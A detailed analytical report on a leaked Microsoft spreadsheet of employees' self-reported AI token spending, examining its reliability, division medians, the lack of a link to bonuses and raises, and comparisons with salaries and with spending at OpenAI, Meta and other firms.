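The extreme cases are unlikely, because some of the 250 surely used AI heavily and others hardly at all. A median between $150 and $300 for the whole group seems a reasonable guess. If Microsoft offered the tracking tool first to teams that use a lot of AI, people without access to it probably used less AI. If it chose the teams for another reason, those with blank entries may have spent ordinary amounts.

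The entries are also unverified, but a few false ones would have little effect on the median. If ten of the 350 entries were invented and all ten were large, removing them would lower the median from $300 to about $284. The mean is far more sensitive to large entries, such as the one for $28,000.

A fault in the tracking tool would distort the data more than a few joke entries would. If the tool counted some tokens twice or used outdated prices, most entries would be wrong in the same direction, and collecting entries from more employees would not correct the error. Microsoft said the tool was in early testing, so such a fault is a real possibility.

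### How many entries each division had

None of the outlets reports how many employees in each division filled in the column. Each division's median is less certain than the overall median because it comes from a smaller group.

If the entries were split evenly among the seven divisions, each would have about 50. Even if those 50 people were a random sample, the division's true median could plausibly differ from the reported one by up to a factor of 1.7. For Cloud and AI, which has a reported median of $325, the range is about $190 to $570. The medians for Security, Microsoft AI, Experiences and Devices, and Azure all fall within this range, so the order of these five middle divisions could easily change with a different set of volunteers.

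The gap between CoreAI and Customer and Partner Solutions is wide enough that their order is unlikely to be reversed. With 50 entries each, the plausible range is about $560 to $1,700 for CoreAI and $77 to $234 for Customer and Partner Solutions. With only 20 entries each, the ranges would widen to $400 to $2,400 and $54 to $330 but still not overlap, though they would overlap with ten entries each. These calculations assume that amounts vary as much within a division as across the whole spreadsheet. The variation within a division is probably somewhat smaller, which would make a reversal even less likely.

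The groups may also differ in ways unrelated to their division. If CoreAI's volunteers were mostly programmers and Security's included many managers, part of the gap between those divisions would reflect their jobs. Comparing only the programmers in each division would avoid this, but the published figures do not separate jobs within a division.

The gap between Cloud and AI, at $325, and Azure, at $241, may mean especially little, given how much the two labels probably overlap.

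### Microsoft's own spending range

Microsoft's internal guidance on Copilot, which is separate from the spreadsheet, says that "many engineers spend in the range of hundreds of dollars a month" and that the range extends to a few thousand dollars, according to ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’*. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* made the guidance public. Microsoft declined to comment when ITPro asked whether the report was accurate.

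The guidance refers to data on engineers' spending. If that means Microsoft's usage records, the range does not depend on volunteers or self-reported entries, which are the spreadsheet's two main weaknesses.

The two sources agree well. The medians for CoreAI, Security, Microsoft AI, and Cloud and AI are well within the hundreds of dollars, and those for Experiences and Devices and Azure are at the lower end. On the lognormal curve, about 70% of all entries lie between $100 and $3,000. The median for Customer and Partner Solutions, $134, is barely within the range, as expected for a division where many people are not engineers.

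The guidance also makes it very unlikely that many people entered credits instead of dollars. If most had, the typical employee in the spreadsheet would have used about $3 worth of AI, far less than Microsoft describes. One or two people could still have made that mistake.

The guidance is a loose check, though. "Many engineers" could mean most of them or a tenth of them, and the range runs from perhaps $200 to $3,000 or more. The guidance supports the general size of the medians but could not distinguish a true median of $300 from one of $600. It also neither confirms nor rules out the entries above $10,000, because a statement about many engineers allows for a few exceptions. If the guidance and the tracking tool rely on the same token counts and prices, an error in those would affect both.

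Figures from other companies suggest that $300 is fairly high, though still ordinary for someone who uses agents. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code costs business customers an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month, and 90% of users stay below $30 on each day they use it. Since a few heavy users pull an average up, the typical developer probably spends less than $150. The Microsoft median is higher, even though it includes people who don't write software.

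People who do not use coding agents spend much less. In the third quarter of 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Enterprise subscription who did not use Claude Code averaged under $75 a month, according to Amplifying's summary of Anthropic's stock-market filing. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500. Even the lowest median at Microsoft, $134, is well above the average for those who did not use Claude Code, probably both because Microsoft employees use more AI than most office workers and because the heavier users among them were more likely to fill in the column.

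An entry of $2,000 in the Microsoft spreadsheet could come from one person who regularly works with coding agents. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison, who calls himself a moderately heavy user of these agents, calculated that his tokens over 30 days would have cost $2,180 at the prices developers pay, about $1,200 of it for Claude Code and $980 for Codex. He paid $200 because he had flat-rate subscriptions.

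### Which claims survive

The $300 median covers only the employees who chose to report. Several articles wrongly applied it to the whole company. Landymore called it the "company-wide median", and TNW wrote about "the median Microsoft employee". The median for the whole company is probably lower, since the volunteers seem likely to use more AI than their colleagues.

For the same reason, multiplying $300 by 223,000 gives an unreliable estimate of Microsoft's total, about $67 million for 28 days. The calculation treats the volunteers as typical, which probably makes the total too high, and uses a median where a mean is needed, which makes it too low. The spreadsheet doesn't show which error is larger.

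Narayan introduced the medians for the divisions as "averages", which most readers take to be means. CoreAI's mean could be well above its median of $975, because at least one person there reported $16,000.

The best-supported claim is that employees' AI spending differs enormously. This would be true even if the $28,000 entry were a joke, because other entries range from a few dollars to $16,000. It also fits what Anthropic, OpenAI and Ramp have found elsewhere. The entries can't reliably rank all seven divisions, but it is fairly safe to say that CoreAI's volunteers used more AI than those in Customer and Partner Solutions, unless the two groups were tiny.

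The $300 median is believable for the people who reported. Microsoft's own guidance makes an amount in the hundreds of dollars likely for its programmers as well. There is no comparable evidence for the many employees in sales, administration and other jobs who never opened the spreadsheet.

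## AI spending and bonuses, raises and promotions

Business Insider found no meaningful link between the AI spending employees reported and their bonus ratings, merit increases (yearly raises in base salary) or chances of promotion, according to InternetUA and 东方财富网. The coverage includes no correlation or other statistic and no description of how Business Insider looked for a link, so a weak correlation can't be ruled out.

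TNW concluded that Microsoft employees who work on AI are paid better, but that using AI heavily does not lead to higher pay. The spreadsheet does not establish the second claim. It fits what is known about how Microsoft sets rewards, but the spreadsheet could easily have missed a real link between AI use and rewards, partly because the AI entries and the rewards cover different periods.

### How Microsoft decides rewards

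Merit increases, annual bonuses and stock awards all depend on individual performance, according to Microsoft's *Corporate U.S. base pay ranges and additional pay information*. Microsoft assesses that performance over its fiscal year, which runs from July to June.

A former Microsoft engineering manager quoted by Deel, a company that sells payroll and HR software, said that reviews start in May, when managers give their first assessments. Managers at each level then compare their assessments and make them consistent, a step known as calibration, the former manager said. They also draw on "Connects", which employees write about their own work and discuss with their managers during the year.

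An undated set of notes, *Microsoft's Approach to Performance & Development & Rewards*, describes similar steps and explains the principles behind them. Rewards depend only on the past fiscal year. The budget is fixed, but Microsoft doesn't decide in advance how many people will get high or low rewards. The notes define good performance as "impact, not activity", where impact means results for the team, customers or the business. The notes have no named author, so they are weaker evidence than Microsoft's own pages.

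The notes also claim that Microsoft does not use performance ratings, which is only narrowly true. TechSpot reported in April 2025 that the company rates employees from 0 to 200, with 100 as the average, and bases bonuses and stock awards on the rating. Taro, a careers site for software engineers, describes the same scale and says employees aren't formally given their rating, so they have to infer it from their pay. *Microsoft introduces secret performance-rating system for managers* (HRKatha, 2023) reports that managers have also sorted employees into four "impact descriptors", including "Lower than Expected Impact", without telling them. The "bonus rating" that Business Insider compared with AI spending is probably the number on the 0 to 200 scale, or an employee's estimate of it.

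Microsoft changed its pay system in April 2026. Managers now choose from five pay options instead of nine, and they no longer have to tie an employee's stock award to the cash bonus, according to HCAMag's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce*. A manager can therefore give someone an average bonus and a large stock award. The outcomes named in the coverage of Business Insider's analysis do not include stock, so the analysis may not capture the rewards for skilled AI users if managers gave them mainly in shares.

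Stock awards might also be the first place a manager's opinion of someone's long-term value shows up. Microsoft's *Stock Awards & ESPP* explains that the annual award is a fixed number of shares, granted on August 31 "to reward impact". Employees receive the shares in portions over several dates and must stay at the company to get them.

Microsoft also pays some roles sales incentives based on revenue or utilization (usually the share of working time billed to customers). A formula may therefore determine part of the variable pay of many people in Customer and Partner Solutions, the sales organization. AI use would raise that part only if it helped them sell more or bill more hours.

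### What Microsoft has told staff about AI use

In June 2025, Julia Liuson, the head of Microsoft's developer division, told managers in an email that "using AI is no longer optional" and asked them to include AI use in their "holistic reflections" on each person's performance and impact (HR Grapevine, 2025, citing Business Insider). The instruction covered competitors' tools as well as Microsoft's own, according to *No Longer Optional* (Davis, 2025). *Microsoft Reportedly Moves to Link Employee Reviews With AI Usage* (Carey, 2025) reported that managers were to consider how effectively employees use AI tools, which is different from how much they spend on them.

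Microsoft was also considering a formal measure of AI use for the following fiscal year, July 2025 to June 2026, which is the year the rewards in the leaked spreadsheet cover. Nothing in the coverage indicates that Microsoft introduced the measure.

Microsoft has been far more explicit about how security affects pay than about how AI use does. In 2024 it made security a "core priority" for every employee and told staff that their contribution would be "a key input for managers in determining impact and recommending rewards", according to an internal document obtained by The Verge. Employees who neglected security could lose out on raises, bonuses and promotions. Liuson emailed the managers of one division about AI use and left them to decide how much it should count.

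That division became part of CoreAI, which has the highest median AI spending in the spreadsheet and is therefore the obvious place to look for evidence that managers rewarded AI use in 2026. But TechRadar reported that CoreAI's head, Jay Parikh, told staff that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for" and that he wanted them to focus on outcomes for customers and the business. The two messages are compatible, because a manager can give an employee credit for using AI well without caring whether the tokens cost $100 or $5,000.

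Business Today's *Bigger rewards, tougher reviews* (2026) describes a November 2026 memo in which Arun Ulagaratchagan, the executive vice president in charge of Azure, announced changes to the division's pay rules. The changes came too late to affect the August rewards. *Microsoft's 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella's template for a company* (Arshad, 2026) reports that Nadella said in December that not every team had "got the memo" on AI. His remark suggests that Microsoft's leadership still wants more teams to change how they work with AI, even as it tries to curb wasteful spending.

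### The AI entries and the rewards cover different periods

The most serious problem with the comparison is timing. Each AI entry covers 28 days, probably in July or August 2026. The rewards are for work done between July 2025 and June 2026, which managers began assessing in May. So for most employees, the comparison is between AI use after the fiscal year ended and rewards for work done during it.

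August spending is still informative if people's habits are stable. Someone who ran agents all day in August had probably used them in the spring too. But AI use was growing quickly, and some employees will have started using agents only recently. Others may have had an unusual month because of a vacation, a large project or a runaway process.

A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Suppose spending over 28 days has a correlation of 0.6 with spending over the review year, which is only a guess. A true correlation of 0.25 between the year's AI use and rewards would then appear as 0.15 in the 28-day data.

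Managers probably couldn't have based rewards on employees' AI spending in dollars for most of the year. GitHub didn't start charging for Copilot by the token until June 1, 2026, and Microsoft's tracking tool was still in early testing in August. A manager who wanted to reward AI use in May would have had to rely on other usage data, the employee's own account or personal impressions.

### How strong a link the data could detect

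The number of entries sets a limit on how weak a correlation an analysis can find. For a random sample of *n* people, the smallest correlation that a standard test would detect four times out of five is roughly:

**r = tanh(2.8 ÷ √(n − 3))**

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which barely changes small values. The 2.8 combines the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance with the 80% chance of detection.

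| Entries compared | Smallest correlation usually detected |
|---|---|
| 350 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.59 |

With all 350 entries, the spreadsheet is large enough to rule out a strong link among the people who filled it in, as long as the amounts are reasonably accurate and the period is representative. If the measured correlation were exactly zero, the true correlation would plausibly lie between about −0.10 and 0.10. The employees were volunteers, so that range might not apply to the rest of Microsoft.

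Data from a single division is much less informative. CoreAI has only 40 entries, so an analysis of them would usually miss a correlation of 0.3, which would be a substantial effect given how many other things influence pay.

Any link between AI spending and pay that 350 entries might miss would involve little money. Suppose merit increases typically differ from the average by 0.8 percentage points, and their correlation with AI spending is 0.15. On the lognormal curve used to estimate the mean, an employee one standard deviation above the median used about $1,400 worth of AI, compared with $300 at the median. That employee's expected raise would be 0.12 percentage points higher, or $240 a year on a $200,000 salary, which is too little to change how most people work.

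Promotions are harder to study because an employee either gets one or does not. If 15% of the 350 earned a promotion, with rates of 20% in the half that spent more on AI and 10% in the other half, a test would detect the difference about three times in four. With rates of 17% and 13%, it would do so less than one time in five. The employees who spent more could therefore have had a noticeably better chance of promotion without a test detecting it.

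### How large entries and small raises affect the result

An ordinary correlation gives great weight to extreme values. On the same lognormal curve, the $28,000 entry alone would account for about 40% of the variation in AI spending, as measured by squared distance from the mean. A poor bonus for that person would noticeably lower the correlation and an excellent one would raise it, even though the entry may be a typing error.

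Using raw dollars can understate a link between rewards and proportional differences in spending. Going from $100 to $1,000 plausibly matters about as much to someone's work as going from $1,000 to $10,000. If so, a correlation of 0.20 between rewards and the logarithm of spending would be only about 0.12 when calculated in dollars. Using ranks or logarithms instead of dollar amounts largely solves this problem. Business Insider may have done so, but this isn't clear from the coverage.

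Raises in the spreadsheet ranged from 0% to 3.5%, which leaves little room for differences. Dinamani (2026), a Tamil newspaper, reports that 91% of Microsoft employees received raises of 5% or less. Both figures could be correct, since raises above 3.5% may have come with promotions.

Many employees get the same raise or the same pay option, so the data can't be used to tell a good year from a slightly better one. This weakens the correlation, while a narrow range alone does not, because correlation doesn't depend on units. If 70% of employees received the middle option and the rest were split evenly between one step up and one step down, a correlation of 0.20 would shrink to about 0.17. That loss is minor compared with the effects of timing and extreme entries.

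Together, though, the three problems could hide a fairly strong link. A true correlation of 0.30 between a year's AI use and an employee's performance, as the manager sees it, would appear as about 0.09 in raw dollars, and a test on 350 entries would detect it only about two times in five. With ranks or logarithms, it would appear as about 0.15, roughly the smallest correlation that a test on 350 entries can reliably detect.

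### Differences between divisions

Combining the divisions can also hide a link between AI spending and bonus ratings within each one. Suppose the correlation were 0.2 in both CoreAI and Customer and Partner Solutions, and each had the same number of entries. CoreAI's median spending is about seven times higher. If its employees' ratings averaged 12 points lower on the 0 to 200 scale, and ratings within each division typically varied by 20 points, the overall correlation would be almost zero. CoreAI's lower ratings would offset the higher ratings that heavy spenders tended to receive within each division.

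A gap that large is unlikely if every division has a similar reward budget relative to its payroll, because average ratings would then be similar across divisions. The difference in spending would still lower the correlation slightly, from 0.2 to about 0.17 in this example.

Differences between divisions could also create a misleading link between AI spending and rewards. If CoreAI had a more generous budget, the two would rise together across the company even if managers ignored AI use. Seniority could hide or exaggerate the link, because managers and senior engineers may use AI differently from junior programmers and have different chances of promotion. It would be better to compare people at the same level in the same division, but dividing the 350 entries that way leaves only a handful of people in most groups.

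### Why heavy users may not have earned more

The simplest explanation, though an incomplete one, is that managers reward results and ignore how much AI someone used to get them. This fits the principle of "impact, not activity" and Parikh's message to his staff. But if AI made people much more productive, managers who rewarded results would still pay heavy users more, even without seeing a usage report.

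How strongly AI spending is correlated with rewards depends on how strongly spending is correlated with output, and output with rewards. Suppose AI spending has a correlation of 0.3 with an employee's output, and output has a correlation of 0.5 with rewards. If spending affects rewards only through output, its correlation with rewards is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The mismatch in timing could reduce that to 0.09. Business Insider could then have found no relationship between spending and rewards even if AI was making a real difference to people's work.

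Another explanation is that spending more on AI does little to increase output. Spending is a poor measure of useful work because the cost of the same task depends on the model and varies even between attempts. Some people may have used tokens just to look busy, and weaker employees may rely on agents to keep up, which would offset the gains of stronger employees.

The spreadsheet cannot be used to test this explanation because it records pay but not output. A convincing study would follow the same developers over time, count finished work that stayed in use, allow for its difficulty, and check whether the developers spent more simply because they had more work. Counting code changes would not be enough, since an agent can produce many small or unnecessary ones. A randomized experiment that gave some teams larger AI budgets than others would answer the question more directly.

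AI use may also have a benefit that hasn't affected pay yet. Rewards are based on a year that ended in June, and much of the growth in agent use was recent. Promotions are likely to take longer than bonuses because managers usually want to see someone work at the higher level for some time. Employees may also keep part of the benefit as free time. TNW has reported that people mostly waste the hours AI saves them rather than using them for other work.

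Managers distribute rewards from a fixed budget, so if AI made everyone at Microsoft 20% more productive, bonuses would stay about where they were. According to the notes on Microsoft's rewards, expectations for successful impact also grow every year. An employee who uses agents to accomplish more may therefore only be keeping up with colleagues who do the same. Even so, employees who use AI least effectively should eventually fall behind, which would link rewards to skilled use of AI, though dollars spent would be a crude measure of that skill.

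Finally, there may be a link that the data were too weak to reveal. The mismatch in timing alone makes this a serious possibility. The results are good evidence that Microsoft did not give large rewards for high AI bills in 2026, but they don't establish whether AI helps employees do better work or whether learning to use agents affects a career.

The first explanation has the most direct support because it matches Microsoft's stated rules, but the others probably contribute too. Managers had little reason to reward spending, the amount spent was a noisy sign of useful work, and the spreadsheet measured spending in the wrong months.

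### Employers that reward AI use

Accenture has gone further than Microsoft. The consulting company began requiring senior staff to use AI or risk missing out on promotion, according to 404 Media. Such a rule would tend to create a link between AI use and promotion even if the tools didn't improve anyone's work, so a link at Accenture would be weak evidence that the tools made staff more productive.

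Rewarding AI use also gives people a reason to use it where it isn't needed. In leaked audio obtained by 404 Media, Accenture discussed how to stop non-technical employees from spending tokens on trivial tasks, such as turning PDFs into presentation slides. Justice Kwak, who leads Accenture's strategy for AI agents, said that some internal data showed non-engineers driving the company's token use. The audio doesn't show that Accenture's promotion rule caused this. The rule applied to senior staff, and the employees converting PDFs may have had nothing to gain from it.

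Uber's experience suggests that encouraging employees to use AI can be expensive even without a promise of promotion. The company told employees to use AI as much as possible, and its chief technology officer later said it had spent its entire AI budget in four months. Uber then capped employees' use of coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor.

An employer that wants to reward good use of AI could ask employees for examples of what they achieved with it, which is closer to what Liuson requested in 2025. Managers would have to judge each case, and their judgments would vary, but employees couldn't earn better reviews just by leaving an agent running overnight.

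## AI spending compared with salaries

For most employees in the spreadsheet, AI costs Microsoft a small fraction of their base salary. The median entry of $300 for 28 days comes to about $3,900 a year, which is 3.5% of the lowest base salary reported and 1.4% of the $280,000 reported at level 67. Only a few people reported spending at a rate that would match a salary over a full year.

### Pay in the spreadsheet

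The lowest base salary is $111,000, at level 59. Level 67 pays $280,000, and some roles in Cloud and AI pay as much as $450,000, according to TNW. The highest base pay at Xbox is around $218,000. Cash bonuses range from $2,000 to $110,000.

Stock awards differ far more than salaries do. Annual awards range from $10,000 to $1.4 million, and the largest are concentrated in Cloud and AI. Engineers who work on generative AI reportedly get larger initial grants than colleagues at the same level in conventional software groups. They also get extra stock outside the yearly review more often. Companies typically use these extra awards to keep people whom a competitor might hire.

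These ranges don't show what a typical participant earns, and the published figures don't link individuals' AI spending to their pay. The calculations below therefore use an illustrative base salary of $180,000.

### AI spending as a share of pay

Multiplying an entry by 365/28 gives the amount for a year.

| AI spending | 28 days | One year | Share of $111,000 | Share of $180,000 | Share of $280,000 |
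|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and Partner Solutions, median | $134 | $1,750 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| All entries, median | $300 | $3,900 | 3.5% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| CoreAI, median | $975 | $12,700 | 11.5% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| CoreAI, highest entry | $16,000 | $209,000 | 188% | 116% | 74% |
| Highest entry of all | $28,000 | $365,000 | 329% | 203% | 130% |

The yearly amounts assume that each employee spends as much in every 28-day period as in the one they reported. This is reasonable for the medians, since one person's busy month offsets another's quiet one, although falling prices could lower them and growing use could raise them. It is a poor assumption for the $28,000 entry, which may reflect an unusual month or a typing error.

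A year of AI spending at the median is about as much as a good raise for a junior employee. The largest raise in the spreadsheet, 3.5%, would give someone on $111,000 another $3,885 a year. The raise is the bigger commitment for Microsoft because it continues every year and later raises build on it, while the company can cut AI spending from one month to the next.

The estimated mean of about $1,000 per 28 days comes to $13,000 a year, or 7% of a $180,000 salary. The lowest possible mean, $344 per 28 days, comes to 2.5%. Even after allowing for the heaviest users, these volunteers' AI spending is probably less than a tenth of their base pay.

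### How much time AI has to save

At 40 hours a week for 52 weeks, an employee on $180,000 costs about $87 an hour. AI pays for itself in working time once it saves this many hours:

**Break-even hours = AI spending ÷ (yearly cost of the employee ÷ 2,080)**

Base salary is only part of what an employee costs. If bonuses, stock, health insurance and payroll taxes add $90,000 a year, an hour of the employee's time costs $130, so AI has to save less time to be worth its cost.

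| AI spending in 28 days | Hours to save at $87 an hour | Hours to save at $130 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $134 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| $300 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| $975 | 11.3 | 7.5 |
| $28,000 | 324 | 216 |

If time is valued at base salary alone, AI must save an employee about 10 minutes per working day to cover the $300 median, and about 34 minutes to cover CoreAI's $975. It is easy to imagine a programmer who uses agents saving that much. The hypothetical agent session would have cost $14.13 on GPT-5.6 Sol during most of August, which is about what the employee earns in 10 minutes.

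The $28,000 entry would have to save 324 hours of work to justify its cost, but a full-time employee works only about 160 hours in 28 days. Speeding up one person's job therefore could not justify the spending. The agents would have to do work that would otherwise have taken two more full-time employees, which is possible for someone who runs many agents on useful tasks.

Someone with the highest base salary, bonus and stock award in the spreadsheet would earn $1.96 million a year, or about $940 an hour, and would need to save only 30 hours to justify $28,000 of AI spending. The person who reported that amount probably earned less, because they worked in Customer and Partner Solutions and the largest stock awards were mostly in Cloud and AI.

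### Time saved and value produced

The break-even calculation assumes that employees use the hours they save for work worth at least what those hours cost. An employee who spends the median $300 but uses only a third of the saved time productively has to save more than 10 hours to break even. Time spent writing instructions for an agent, checking its work and fixing its mistakes also has to be subtracted from the hours saved.

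When an employee saves an hour by using AI, Microsoft still pays the same salary and doesn't get $87 back. Its net spending therefore rises unless it hires fewer people or the extra work brings in money.

AI can also produce value without saving anyone time, which a calculation based on hours would leave out. For example, an agent might find a security flaw that no employee would have looked for, and preventing one serious breach could be worth more than years of AI spending.

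DX, a company that sells software for measuring engineers' productivity, reports in its *AI coding assistant pricing and ROI guide (2026)* that the median gain from AI coding tools is 7.76% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Most organizations gain between 5% and 15%. At $87 an hour, a 7% gain in output would cover CoreAI's median spending, and a 2.2% gain would cover the overall median.

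So the ordinary amounts in the spreadsheet are plausibly worth the money, though only barely in CoreAI's case. Pull requests, like other counts of code changes, also tend to overstate output. DX found in its report on the second quarter of 2026 that median quarterly AI spending in the technology sector had grown almost 28-fold in a year, to about $44,000 per organization, without a clear return.

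AI spending can break even overall when some of it is wasted. The first $100 might save an employee five hours and the next $200 none. The full $300 would still pay for itself, but Microsoft would do better to spend only $100.

### Does AI cost more than employees?

In the spring of 2026, several outlets reported that AI had become more expensive than the people using it, and two of them tied the claim to Microsoft. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026) ran in Fortune on May 22 under a headline stating that AI costs more than paying human employees. The "Microsoft reports" were news stories that the company was canceling most of its licenses for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and moving engineers to a GitHub Copilot tool. The article gives no figures for what Microsoft spent on AI or on the staff who used it. Microsoft may also have had reasons other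 than cost to prefer its own product to a competitor's.

Windows Central then made a stronger claim in *Microsoft's own data suggests AI is more expensive than hiring humans*. The article contained no Microsoft data and relied on Fortune's article and the secondhand story of a half-billion-dollar Claude bill.

Most of this coverage draws on one quotation. On April 26, Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) quoted Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, as saying of his own team that "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Fortune (2026) repeated the quotation two days later. Tech Brew's *AI is so expensive that humans look cheap again* (2026) used it on May 1 alongside a Claude invoice for $113,000 a month, and Angelo used it three weeks after that.

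Catanzaro is a credible source on his own team, but its AI costs are a poor guide to those of office work. A deep-learning group presumably uses many chips to train and test models, which would be expensive even if nobody on the team used a coding assistant.

Uber, another common example, used up its AI budget early in the year. That shows the budget was too low for the demand, but not how the spending compared with salaries. The limit Uber later set, which ITPro puts at $1,500 a month per employee, would come to $18,000 a year, far below what a US programmer earns.

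The spreadsheet, which became public three months later, contradicts the headlines for nearly everyone in it. To match a base salary of $180,000, an employee would have to use about $13,800 worth of AI every 28 days. Of the roughly 350 entries, the outlets named three above that amount, and the lognormal curve predicts two or three. The share is probably lower across Microsoft as a whole.

The claim is true of some companies. Epoch AI found in *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* that Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, spend more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. These companies need compute to train models and serve customers.

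Very small teams can also spend heavily on AI. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, much of the three-person team's bill came from a faster, more expensive mode. Without it, the team's agents would have cost about $300,000 a month, or $100,000 per person.

A company deciding whether to use AI for a particular job needs to compare what the job costs with and without AI, rather than AI spending with salaries. An AI bill larger than payroll could still be good value if the agents did ten times as much work as the staff, while a bill of 2% of payroll could be a waste.

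Most businesses also seem to be paying for AI in addition to staff. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) used data from the corporate card company Ramp to show that businesses' token use, like their card spending, stays steady through the workweek and then falls sharply. Agents that worked around the clock without people would produce a flatter pattern. This suggests that people still start and supervise most of the work, but the evidence is indirect, since a customer service agent that worked entirely alone would also be busiest when customers are at work.

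### Jensen Huang's rule

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks companies should spend far more on AI per engineer than the Microsoft entries show. On the All-In podcast in March 2026, he said he would "go ape" if an engineer or AI researcher earning $500,000 a year used only $5,000 worth of tokens, and he would be "deeply alarmed" by anything below $250,000, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"*. He compared such an engineer to a chip designer who insists on using paper and pencil instead of design software.

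Huang called this a thought experiment, but he said Nvidia pays people salaries of $500,000 "all the time" (Buntz, 2026, *Nvidia CEO says elite engineers and AI researchers should spend at least*).

By this standard, almost everyone in the spreadsheet uses too little AI. The median of $3,900 a year is below even the $5,000 that would make Huang lose his temper, although most of the employees presumably earn much less than $500,000. Half of a $180,000 base salary is $90,000 a year, or about $6,900 per 28 days, which is 23 times the median. On the lognormal curve, only about seven of the 350 entries would reach that amount. Only the $28,000 entry exceeds Huang's $250,000 a year.

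Huang benefits when engineers buy more tokens, because this adds to the demand for the Nvidia chips that most AI companies use. In March he said he saw at least $1 trillion in demand through 2027 (Angelo, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks $1 trillion won't be enough*). Nvidia's revenue in its latest fiscal year was $215.9 billion. He may still be right, and he may well know better than most executives what engineers can do with AI, but he has offered no calculation showing why the figure should be half of salary rather than a tenth or twice as much.

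If an engineer's output is worth what the company pays for it, spending half a salary on tokens makes sense only if it raises output by at least 50%. Huang expects a much larger gain, and has said that tokens could make engineers "amplified 10 times". The median gain that DX measured, 7.76%, would justify only about $39,000 of tokens for an engineer on $500,000. Companies usually hope to earn more from engineers' work than they pay for it, which would justify spending more on tokens, but the work would have to be worth far more than the salary to justify $250,000.

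Another weakness of the rule is that it doesn't adjust for price changes. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, an engineer who relied on that model could do the same work for a fifth of the money. To keep spending half a salary, the engineer would have to give the model five times as much work, even though a company that cares about results would welcome the lower bill.

Huang's comparison with design software has the same problem. A chip designer who refuses to use the software is probably making a mistake, but nobody judges designers by how much their software costs.

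### Token budgets as part of pay

In March, Huang also said he could imagine every Nvidia engineer having an annual token budget worth about half of their base pay, on top of their salary. He described the number of tokens that come with a job as "one of the recruiting tools in Silicon Valley".

The investor Tunguz makes a related case for treating AI use as compensation. His annualized AI spending rose from $7,200 to more than $100,000 within two quarters as he gave agents more of his to-do list. Someone who works that way would plausibly choose a job with a generous AI budget over one without.

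Tunguz then switched to an open-source model, which took a weekend of testing. His experience shows why the dollar value of a token budget is a poor measure of what an employee receives. If a cheaper model can do the same work, a $20,000 budget may be as useful as a $100,000 one.

A token budget also differs from pay in that employees can't spend it on rent, save it or take it with them when they leave. They use it to do the employer's work, and the employer benefits from the results. In that respect, it resembles a fast laptop or a well-equipped laboratory. Good equipment can attract people to a job, but few would accept it in place of part of their salary.

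There is no sign that Microsoft treats AI spending as pay. It appears beside salary, bonus and stock in the spreadsheet because employees put the column there. Adding it to the other columns would overstate what employees earn. For the person who entered $28,000, the overstatement would be $365,000 over a year.

### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI's researchers come closest to Huang's target. The median researcher uses $600 worth of AI a day, which is $156,000 a year if that figure covers only working days, or $219,000 if it covers every day. The top tenth of researchers each use more than $7,000 worth a day, or at least $1.8 million a year.

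These amounts are recent. Willison read OpenAI's chart as showing about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. OpenAI says that by mid-August, agents in its research organization were running for a combined 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The company counts everyone in that organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

Most employers can't copy OpenAI's spending on AI. OpenAI runs its own models, so it doesn't pay the prices it charges customers. It also sells a product that its researchers improve by using agents. A bank that spent $150,000 a year on AI for each programmer would have to pay most of that to other companies.

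Meta employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to an internal leaderboard covering more than 85,000 people. The Pragmatic Engineer calculated that this would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $10,600 per employee. Assuming Meta gets a discount, it guessed that the real cost was at least $100 million, or about $1,200 per employee.

The $900 million estimate is probably far too high, even at list price. It works out to about $15 per million tokens. Agents mostly reuse cached tokens, which cost much less, so the hypothetical session on Claude Opus 5 averages $1.23 per million. At that price, Meta's tokens would cost about $74 million, or $870 per employee. The higher estimate could be right only if the leaderboard left out cached tokens or if Meta's employees used AI very differently from other companies' programmers.

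Meta's average of roughly $900 to $1,200 over 30 days is close to the estimated mean of $1,000 over 28 days for the Microsoft volunteers. The groups aren't equivalent, because Meta's figure covers most of its workforce and Microsoft's covers people who chose to report. Meta's total also includes tokens that employees used to climb the leaderboard. Still, the comparison makes Microsoft's heavy users look less exceptional than the gap between $300 and $10,600 does.

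### What companies spend on each developer

Spending per developer has risen quickly from a low base. DX's *How are engineering leaders approaching 2026 AI tooling budgets?* reports a poll of 275 engineering leaders about their 2025 budgets. The largest group, 38.4%, spent between $101 and $500 per developer on AI tools that year.

By June 2026, nearly a quarter of technology leaders were spending $200 to $500 per developer a month on tokens for coding, and about 6% were spending more than $2,000. These figures are from the research firm Gartner, cited in Jellyfish's *How to Measure the True Cost of AI Coding Tools per Developer*. DX's 2026 guide gives a similar range of $200 to $600 a month for teams that use agents as well as simpler tools.

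Microsoft's median of $300 for 28 days, or about $325 a month, is within both ranges, even though the spreadsheet includes people who don't write software. CoreAI's median is well above DX's range.

Records of actual use show lower figures. At a typical customer of Jellyfish, which sells engineering management software, the median user's cost rose from about $5 a month to $81 in ten months. At the 75th-percentile company, it rose from $10 to $170. By March 2026, Jellyfish had found the first individuals whose tokens cost more in a month than a junior developer earns, so spending like the $28,000 entry does occur elsewhere.

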